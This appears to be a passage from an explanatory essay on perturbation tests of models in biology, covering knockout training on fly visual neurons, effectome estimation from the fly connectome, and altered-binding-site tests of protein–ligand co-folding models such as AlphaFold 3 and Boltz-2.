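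This is a success for built-in biology, but a much smaller one than in the simulation. The constrained network predicted the effects of silencing well in three areas: the one that first receives signals from the whisker, one involved in preparing to lick, and one that controls the tongue and jaw. It underestimated the effects in the other three. The researchers also set the strength of the simulated light to the value that best reproduced the measured licking, so the disturbed sessions influenced the predictions, but only through that setting.

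### Training on silenced flies

Researchers can train a network on disturbances instead of saving them for the final test. Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues did this for fruit fly courtship in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (2024). A male chases a female and sings to her by vibrating a wing. Much of the visual information that guides him passes from the eye's processing centres to the rest of the brain through a few dozen types of *LC neurons*. The researchers genetically blocked the output of 23 types, one type per group of flies, and filmed 459 courting pairs, including 75 with unaltered males.

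Their network has a narrow layer of 23 units, one for each silenced neuron type. An ordinary convolutional network before this layer processes about 300 milliseconds of what the male sees, and a densely connected network after it predicts his movements and song. Neither network's wiring is modeled on biology. Cowley and colleagues link the 23 units to the biological neurons through what they call *knockout training*. Whenever the network trains on a male with, say, silenced LC11 neurons, they set the LC11 unit to zero.

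Suppose that a male's speed is 2 × (the female's apparent size) + 3 × (her position). Films of unaltered males would not show which type of neuron carries which quantity. But if males with silenced LC11 neurons move at a speed of 3 × (her position), training will push the LC11 unit to carry her apparent size. Each unit's name determines when it is silenced, unlike the names in a pathway network, so two units with different roles can't swap names without making the predictions worse. The data still don't determine the scale of a unit's activity.

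The network reproduced the average differences in behaviour between the 23 groups of males. This is weak evidence of mechanism, because the network had trained on flies from the same groups. Recordings that were not used in training provide better evidence. Cowley and colleagues measured the activity of five LC types while males watched an artificial female change position, size and angle. They compared each type only with the unit of the same name, after putting both on a common scale. The units accounted for about 35% of the non-noise variation in the recordings. Networks of the same design did worse when trained without knockouts or with dropout, which silences units at random. An untrained network did worse still.

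So silencing the right unit for the right flies does bring the units closer to the real cell types they are named after. When Cowley and colleagues predicted each real type from a fitted sum of all 23 units, the figure rose to about 65%, so some of the information that an LC type carries in the fly must be in units with other names. Knockout training reduces this leakage but does not eliminate it. The recorded flies also had their heads fixed in place and were not courting, so even a perfect model of courtship might not have reached 100%.

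Silencing one type at a time can also miss what a type does. If either of two types is enough to keep a male singing, silencing one alone changes nothing, so the training data contain no evidence of what either does. In the flies Cowley and colleagues tested, silencing any single type was less damaging than blindness. They acknowledge that their method cannot infer the role of a type whose loss has no visible effect.

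Cowley and colleagues mainly conclude that many LC types work together to guide courtship, including some known for their role in escape. In the model, switching off one unit at a time hardly affected the predictions, but switching off certain groups changed them. They did not silence such groups in flies. *Visual recognition of the anteroposterior female body axis*, a fly study from 2026, also finds that male courtship depends on several independent populations of these neurons, which supports the general conclusion but not the model's specific groupings. Silencing even a few of the 253 possible pairs of the 23 types in flies would be a much harder test of the model than silencing single types, which it was trained on.

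### From connectome to effectome

Researchers can also disturb neurons to measure directly how strongly one affects another, which a connectome does not show. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) calls the complete set of these causal effects an *effectome* and proposes a way to estimate it.

Passive recordings can mislead here, because two neurons may rise and fall together only because a third one drives both. Suppose that neurons X and Y have no effect on each other but share a hidden input Z, and that a laser adds a random signal L to X alone:

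X = L + Z

Y = Z

If L and Z vary independently and by equal amounts, an ordinary regression of Y on X gives an effect of 0.5, which is entirely false. Pospisil and colleagues instead use the laser as an *instrumental variable*, something that can influence Y only by way of X. The estimate is then

effect of X on Y = (covariance of L and Y) / (covariance of L and X)

Here the laser has no connection with Z, so the top line is zero and the estimate is correctly zero. The method works even though nobody has recorded Z.

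A whole fly brain has more than 10 billion possible effects to estimate, and simple estimates of them would be extremely noisy. Pospisil and colleagues therefore use the connectome to assume, before seeing any data, that each effect is roughly proportional to the number of synapses and has the sign of the connection, much as in the fly model. They hold this assumption firmly for pairs of neurons with no synapses, where the effect should be close to zero, and more loosely for connected pairs. Only about 0.01% of pairs are connected, so the firm assumption about unconnected pairs removes most of the noise.

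The connectome constrains the estimates here less than the mask constrains a pathway network, because with enough stimulation data the estimates converge on the true effects even if the connectome is wrong. This seems a better way to use an imperfect biological record when the aim is to learn how the organism works.

So far the evidence comes from simulations. In one with 121,327 neurons, using the connectome cut the squared error at least tenfold. The true effects in that simulation were an altered version of the connectome, so the connectome was bound to be quite a good starting assumption. Pospisil and colleagues accept that in a living fly the effects may be only weakly related to synapse counts and will probably change with the state of the brain. Their equations are also linear, so each estimate describes only the response to a small disturbance while the brain is in its current state.

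No experimenter could stimulate every neuron separately, so they also used the connectome to predict which circuits most influence the brain's activity. Each of the ten most influential patterns depended mainly on about 50 neurons. Other researchers had already identified one of the circuits as likely to compare motion seen by the two eyes. No one yet knows whether stimulating these circuits will produce the predicted effects.

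### Ligands that stay in ruined binding sites

Outside neuroscience, disturbances have exposed a weakness in some of the most accurate networks in biology. *Co-folding models* predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein together with a *ligand*, a smaller molecule that attaches to it, such as a drug. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position in about 81% of cases, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. This accuracy might mean that the models have learned the forces that hold a ligand in place.

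Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by disrupting the binding site in the input, because co-folding models have no part labelled "electrical attraction" to switch off. They used three ways of replacing the amino acids that touch the ligand. *Removal* swapped them all for glycine, the smallest amino acid, which eliminates most of the contacts. *Packing* swapped them all for phenylalanine, whose bulk fills the space. *Inversion* swapped each one for an amino acid with very different properties.

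They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier. After removal, all four models they tested (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) still placed ATP in much the same way. After packing, some moved it slightly, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept it entirely inside the site. Several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. CDK2 was in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test with MEK1, which was not. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed to place the ligand correctly even in the unaltered protein. The other three placed it correctly and kept it in almost the same position through all three changes.

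Masters and colleagues also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Whichever way they altered the binding site, more than half of the ligands the model had placed correctly stayed where they were. Among high-confidence predictions, 78% were correct for unaltered proteins, and 42% to 52% still had the ligand in its original position after the change.

The researchers checked their expectations for CDK2 with physical simulations, which estimate how often a ligand stays bound, but they did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory. In the simulations, ATP was bound 61% of the time in the unaltered site, 42% after removal and 0% after packing or inversion. The removal test is therefore weaker than it looks, because ATP might well stay in a site lined with glycine, but the results for packing and inversion are much harder to defend.

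In another test, Masters and colleagues added *methyl groups*, which are small clusters of atoms, to glucose one at a time. These make it harder for the sugar to fit and to form bonds with the protein. Chai-1 placed the sugar outside its site after the first addition, which they count as the expected response. But in their own simulations, the sugar was still bound 81% of the time after one addition and only 6% after two. A model can therefore respond to a disturbance and still be wrong about how large it must be to prevent binding.

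Masters and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the failures. Most of these models look up related proteins and known structures before predicting. Changing about ten amino acids hardly affects which relatives the search finds, so the model receives nearly the same information as before.

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, found similar behaviour in the protein itself. They altered 200 proteins with mutations chosen to be as disruptive as possible. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall shape with 40% of the amino acids changed. It was just as unresponsive for 15 proteins known from experiments to switch to another shape, even when the mutations were in the regions responsible for the switch. ESMFold, which does not look up related proteins,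 responded more. That fits the explanation, but ESMFold also differs in other ways, and the study did not establish whether its altered structures were correct.

### Newer structure predictors

In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) tested Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, on a protein with two pockets and a ligand that can occupy either. With that ligand alone, Boltz-2 put it in the main pocket with a probability of 99.97%. When Hasyim added a second ligand that also binds in the main pocket, the first one moved to the other pocket with a probability of 99.99%, as it does in experiments. Boltz-2 responded correctly to the disturbance, but its training data included structures showing these arrangements, so it may have memorized them. The MEK1 structure that Masters and colleagues used also predates the end of Boltz-2's training data, so it can't serve as an unseen case for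 this model.

Hasyim found better evidence of learned physics in a bacterial protein. Boltz-2 produced a half-open shape of the protein that was absent from its training data, and two sets of physical energy calculations supported this shape, one more weakly than the other. But Boltz-2 gave a small test protein a 0.0025% chance of being unfolded, whereas the experimental figure is about 45%. Hasyim concludes that the model has both learned some physics and memorised known structures.

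Mutations are still difficult for Boltz-2. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predicted changes of shape with measured ones and finds that Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3 have similarly limited accuracy, especially for the most disruptive mutations. In *BoltzOmics*, Boltz-2's predictions of how strongly drugs bind correlate with experiments at about 0.75 for normal proteins and 0.48 to 0.60 for mutated ones. Older docking programs reach only about 0.4 on the mutated proteins, so Boltz-2 still responds to mutations to a useful degree.

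A model can place a ligand correctly and still get the site around it wrong. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* describes a drug bound to the protein LRRK2 in which one amino acid points in a direction never seen before 2025. Boltz-2 and RoseTTAFold3 placed the drug to within 1.3 ångströms but gave that amino acid its familiar orientation. Isomorphic Labs reports that its newer design system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult set of unfamiliar complexes. That makes it less likely that the system succeeds through simple memorisation, but only tests on altered binding sites would show whether it has the same weakness.

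### When a perturbation test misleads

A perturbation test can be too easy to pass. If silencing any of the areas between a mouse's whisker and its jaw makes licking less likely, almost any model in which signals travel from whisker to jaw will predict the direction of the change, however the areas are connected. Predicting the size and timing of the change, and how each area is affected, is much harder. Even predicting the size correctly may not show that the model's parts are right. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that a model made good predictions about blocking part of a pathway although none of its individual parameters was well determined.

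A correct model can also fail this kind of test. Suppose cell types P and Q together make a fly move at a speed of 10, with P contributing 6 and Q contributing 4. A model with these values predicts a speed of 4 when P is silent. But if the fly adapts by doubling Q's contribution, its actual speed is 8. A wrong model in which P contributes 2 and Q contributes 8 would predict that speed correctly, so knockout training on this fly would teach a network the wrong value for P.

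A nervous system is more likely to compensate for a disturbance that lasts longer. In the mouse experiments, the light silenced an area for part of a single trial, which left little time to adapt. Cowley and colleagues' flies had a lasting genetic block, so their nervous systems had much longer to compensate. The altered males also had different experiences. Males without working LC9 neurons, for example, spent much less time near the female and so saw her differently. The network received a reconstruction of what each male saw, which helps, but it would have had few examples of such a male close to the female.

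The simulated disturbance also has to match the real one. Sourmpis and colleagues simulated silencing an area by driving the units that stood for inhibitory cells. In a generic network, those units don't necessarily inhibit anything, so driving them may not have silenced the area. That is a fair criticism of a network whose units are supposed to stand for particular cells. Setting every unit in the area to zero would instead have tested whether the network had the right connections between areas, and the generic network might have done better.

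In a review published with *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, a referee suggested that training on disturbed trials might make some of the biological constraints unnecessary. Such a network could be very useful for predicting experiments, but success on the same disturbances would then be ordinary held-out accuracy. The referee therefore proposed testing the network on new disturbances, such as those applied to units that nobody had disturbed during training.

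Sourmpis and colleagues describe a way to choose new disturbances that are also much finer. For a small extra current Δu into each of several neurons, the change in jaw movement Y is approximately

ΔY ≈ (dY/du₁)Δu₁ + (dY/du₂)Δu₂ + (dY/du₃)Δu₃ + …

A fitted network provides all these slopes at once, so researchers can pick the few neurons that should increase movement most and those that should reduce it most. In simulations where one of their fitted networks stood in for the mouse, stimulating 20 neurons for a tenth of a second changed the movement in the predicted direction. The same experiment in a real mouse would test predictions about particular neurons instead of whole areas. A network that had only the broad flow of signals right would probably fail that test.
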